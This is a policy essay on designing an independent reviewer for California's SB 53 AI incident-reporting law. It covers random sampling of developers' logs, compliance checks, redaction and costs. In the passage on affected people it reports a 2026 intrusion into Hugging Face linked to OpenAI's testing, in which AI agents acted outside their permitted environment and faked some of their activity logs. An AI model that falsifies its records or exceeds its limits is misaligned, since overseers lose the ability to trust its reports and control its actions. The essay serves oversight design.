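Suppose a developer wrongly left 5% of its logged events unreported. An event drawn at random then has a 95% chance of not being one of them, so the chance that 60 random draws all miss the problem is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly unreported event. Auditors call this discovery sampling, and the US audit office's guide, GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, has a section on it.

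| Share of logged events wrongly left unreported | Chance that 60 random events include at least one | Random events needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

If the reviewer finds no failures among the 60, the true rate is probably below 5%, but it may not be zero. If the reviewer finds three, the best estimate is 5%, though anything from about 1% to 14% is plausible. That is enough to say the developer has a problem, but not to rank it against a competitor.

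Sixty events that the developer chose would carry no such guarantee. If 50 of 1,000 logged events were wrongly unreported, the developer could choose all sixty from the other 950. Even an honest developer could produce a skewed sample, because staff who are asked for examples will tend to pick well-documented files, and those are probably the events they handled best. The case studies that GCHQ supplied to Anderson in 2016 had the same weakness.

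Five per cent would be a very high rate for a raw log, though, because most alerts are false alarms. If a log held 20,000 alerts, SB 53 covered 20 of them, and the developer reported only ten of those 20, the ten missing incidents would be 0.05% of the log. A random sample of 60 alerts would include at least one of them only about 3% of the time.

The reviewer can improve the odds by sorting the log first. One group might contain every event that reached a senior manager or in which a model acted outside its permitted environment. If that group has 200 events and eight of the ten missing incidents, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of the eight about 95% of the time. The other two are among the 19,800 minor alerts. The hospital study suggests that staff will misjudge some serious events as minor, so the reviewer should sample those alerts too, and admit that a small sample will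 probably miss both incidents.

Financial auditors have useful rules for this work. The sampling standard from the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires auditors to give every item a chance of selection and to count an item as a deviation if they cannot test it by any suitable method. Under the second rule, a reviewer would count a lost or withheld file against a developer just as it would count a failure to report an incident.

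### Testing compliance

For each of the 60 events, the reviewer and a technical adviser decide whether SB 53 required a report, whether the developer filed one on time, and whether it was accurate. They also check what the Office of Emergency Services did with it.

These decisions need skill. If the reviewer recognises only half of the unreported incidents, the chance of finding one falls from 95% to 78%. The decisions also take time. At one working day per event, reviewing 60 events for each of five developers would take 300 days, while the UK terrorism reviewer works about 156 days a year. A reviewer without staff would have to draw one sample from the whole industry and could not judge individual companies.

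To answer the second question, the reviewer can apply other laws' definitions to the same events. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The bill's definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. Developers would have 72 hours to report, starting when they have good reason to believe an incident has happened. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is based mainly on harm that has already occurred, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026).

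Suppose one of the 60 events was reportable under SB 53 and nine were reportable under the bill. Legislators could then estimate how many more reports a wider definition would produce, and read short descriptions of the events the current definition leaves out.

### Hearing affected people

Logs don't record everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. KQED reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. The agents had also faked some of their activity logs, so a reviewer who relied only on OpenAI's records might have had an incomplete list to sample from.

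The reviewer also collects incident reports from outside sources, including hacked companies, maintainers of open-source software, cloud providers, and current and former employees who may want to speak privately. The public can also send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's optional, so the reviewer should try to read any that nobody has opened.

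The reviewer then checks the logs against each outside incident. If six of the 20 incidents the reviewer learns of from other people are missing from the developers' records, the 60 events came from a list with serious gaps, and the reviewer has to say so in the report.

The law also affects developers, whose compliance staff may show that a duty costs a great deal and gives officials very little information. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent incidents, which would let engineers deal with the problem before writing about it. A reviewer who never asked about costs would miss much of the evidence on whether the law works.

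### Security and trade secret checks

By August the reviewer has a draft and sends each developer the passages about it. The developer has two weeks to object, naming the words it wants removed and the harm that publishing them would do. The FRONTIER Act bill has a similar rule for developers' own publications. Developers would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the removed text for at least five years, and send the government an unredacted copy.

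Publishing the main results should cause little trouble, because a competitor learns nothing useful from the fact that a developer failed to report three events out of 60. Keeping the developers anonymous is harder, because California has only a handful of them and readers may be able to guess which company a figure describes. It would be simpler to name the companies and withhold technical details.

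Classified material would be a bigger problem for this reviewer, because a state cannot give its officials a right to read federal secrets. If the NSA took over the investigation of an incident, the reviewer might learn only that a file existed. A federal reviewer with clearance could read the file, but would still need rules on what to publish. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) recommends that a new testing body define three levels of disclosure from the start, with ratings made public, findings shared confidentially with the developer, and details of capabilities classified. It warns that officials will otherwise classify more and more. The same levels would suit a reviewer.

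### Publication and the government's reply

The reviewer delivers the report on 1 September. The statute that created the office requires publication within 30 days, and the government must reply by the end of the year. For each recommendation, the government has to state whether it accepts it, who will act, and by when. A promise to "consider" a recommendation counts as a refusal until the government acts on it.

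The next year's sample can give some evidence of whether anything has improved. But if six of 60 events were wrongly unreported in 2027 and two of 60 in 2028, a gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed. Ministers and developers would still be tempted to call the drop progress, so the reviewer should publish the margin of error next to the figures.

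### Speed

On 29 April 2026, the British government published Hall's report on terrorism law in 2024, 16 months after that year ended. The reviewer's website announced it on 29 May in *Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026). By contrast, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four new models from Google DeepMind in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, which DeepMind may not keep up, a developer would release about 40 models in 16 months.

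The delay would matter more for some findings than for others. A definition that leaves out near misses has the same defect whichever model is current, but a finding that a developer's monitoring works could be out of date before the report is published.

California's response to the Hugging Face incident shows how quickly a reviewer might need to work. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and the Assembly committee held its hearing 20 days later. By August OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter bill, was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the state's proposals of 18 November, which were wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order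 emergency shutdowns. An annual report on 2026 would appear in the spring of 2028 if it were published at the British pace.

A reviewer could have written a four- or five-page note in time for the August hearing, explaining which of SB 53's conditions the incident met and what other incidents the definition would miss. But early facts are often wrong or incomplete. A reviewer writing in July would have relied on OpenAI's account and might have reported that there was no clear sign of deception. The reviewer should label such notes provisional and correct them publicly.

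An incident review would take perhaps two or three months and could go deeper. METR and Redwood Research published theirs about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had limited them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A reviewer with legal access could have examined both. However, a dramatic incident may be unrepresentative, and investigating every one would leave no time for the random sample. Commissioned reports similarly crowded out Anderson's routine work.

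Advice on bills may have the most influence per page, because legislators have not yet made up their minds. The Home Office terms for the UK terrorism reviewer allow the reviewer to comment on new legislation. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. A reviewer could have told legislators what existing audits had missed. The drawback is that the same reviewer later has to judge a law that follows their advice.

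These formats suit different purposes, and a small office can't do all of them well. At a guess, the annual sample should take about half the reviewer's time, leaving the rest for notes, bills and one or two incident reviews. Without the sample, the reviewer would mostly comment on whatever was in the news.

### Failure modes and safeguards

All but one of the precedents in this table come from the existing reviewers or the Huawei centre. The early signs and safeguards are inferences from them, and nobody has tested the whole set.

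| Failure | Precedent | Early sign | Safeguard | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Anderson wondered whether time with port officers had shaped his views | Approvals rest on examples that officials or developers chose | One long, non-renewable term; random samples; a public list of meetings and job offers | A slow, sincere change of outlook |
| Vacancy or dismissal | The US board fell to one member in January 2025; Australia's post has stood empty for long periods | No successor named three months before a term ends | A deputy who takes over automatically; removal only for stated misconduct | American courts may not enforce limits on a president's power to dismiss |
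| Refused access | OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days | Summaries arrive in place of files | A legal right to records; untestable files count as failures; published refusals | Records abroad, and records nobody knows to ask for |
| Lack of technical skill | The Huawei centre inspected incomplete code for some time | Reports repeat developers' explanations without testing them | Full-time engineers; a technical deputy who can publish a dissent | Few experts have no ties to developers |
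| Lateness | Hall's report on 2024 took 16 months | Finished drafts wait with ministers | A 30-day publication deadline; short notes | Models change faster than any careful report |
| Narrow remit | The UK reviewer may review only the laws that Parliament names | Major incidents fall just outside the statute | A remit defined by subject, with freedom to choose topics | Governments may act through contracts or informal pressure |
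| Being ignored | Ministers accepted seven of Hall's ten recommendations, but five only promised talks or thought | Replies that "note" or "consider" | A deadline for replies; a yearly list of unkept promises; powers that expire unless renewed | A government with a majority can still refuse |
| Veil effect | A judge used Lord Carlile's reports to help dismiss a traveller's case | Someone quotes an approval of the law as proof that a model is safe | A first page that lists what the reviewer did not examine; an expiry date on each approval | People can quote the approval and leave out the limits |

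Vacancy is the best-documented failure, since all three countries have experienced it. It is also among the easiest to prevent, at least where courts would uphold the safeguards. Capture is harder to assess. The random sample helps by stopping officials and developers from choosing the evidence, but a reviewer who has come to share their outlook could still decide that each doubtful event fell just outside the definition. Publishing short, anonymised accounts of these events would let readers check some of those decisions.

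Some safeguards make other failures more likely. A long term in office protects a good reviewer but also keeps a bad one in place. Hiring engineers from developers adds technical skill but brings some risk of capture. The field is also small. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser had moved to OpenAI.

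Refused access and lack of skill may be the most dangerous combination of failures, because each can hide the other. A reviewer who doesn't know how a developer monitors its agents won't know which logs to request, so the developer can answer every request in full without revealing much.

### Other uses of the money

The Home Office pays the UK terrorism reviewer £1,300 a day, plus expenses and tax. At that rate, 300 days of examining events from five developers would cost £390,000. With secure offices, legal advice and time for notes and incident reviews, an AI reviewer might cost around £1 million a year. This rough estimate could easily be too low, because AI engineers can earn more elsewhere.

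For £1 million, a government could buy about 770 days of work at that rate, or three to four full-time people. That is too few to build a regulator, since even the Huawei centre, which examined one company's equipment, needed about ten times as many people. Where a regulator already exists, three more inspectors could open many of the same files as the reviewer, and their office could punish what they found. But they would be unlikely to report that their own employer had misread the law or ignored a warning.

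In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Nguyen and colleagues note that such proposals assume industry funding. If developers paid for the regulator, public money might do more good paying for someone to check it.

A national audit office may be the strongest alternative to a new reviewer. It already has staff, experience of sampling and a right to see most government files, and it wouldn't close if one person resigned. The hospital study, the best model for the reviewer's method, came from an inspector general's office that already existed. But an audit office would need a new legal right to see developers' records. It may also have to avoid the most important question about a law, since British legislation bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of policy objectives.

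Technical staff for a parliamentary committee would be the quickest option. They could have briefed members before the August hearing, and would help legislators make better use of everyone else's reports. But they could analyse only what the committee obtained. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Committee staff also work for politicians and may lose their jobs after an election.

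The best choice probably depends on what a country already has. Where developers have no duty to report incidents, as in Britain, the first £1 million would do more good by helping to set up such a duty and an office to receive the reports, because a reviewer would otherwise have no reporting law to review. Where a law and a regulator exist, a unit inside the audit office with access to developers could do most of the work in the example above. A separate reviewer would also be free to say that the law itself is wrong and, at national level, would be cleared to read intelligence files. Those advantages matter most for something like Executive Order 14409, where much of the evidence is classified.
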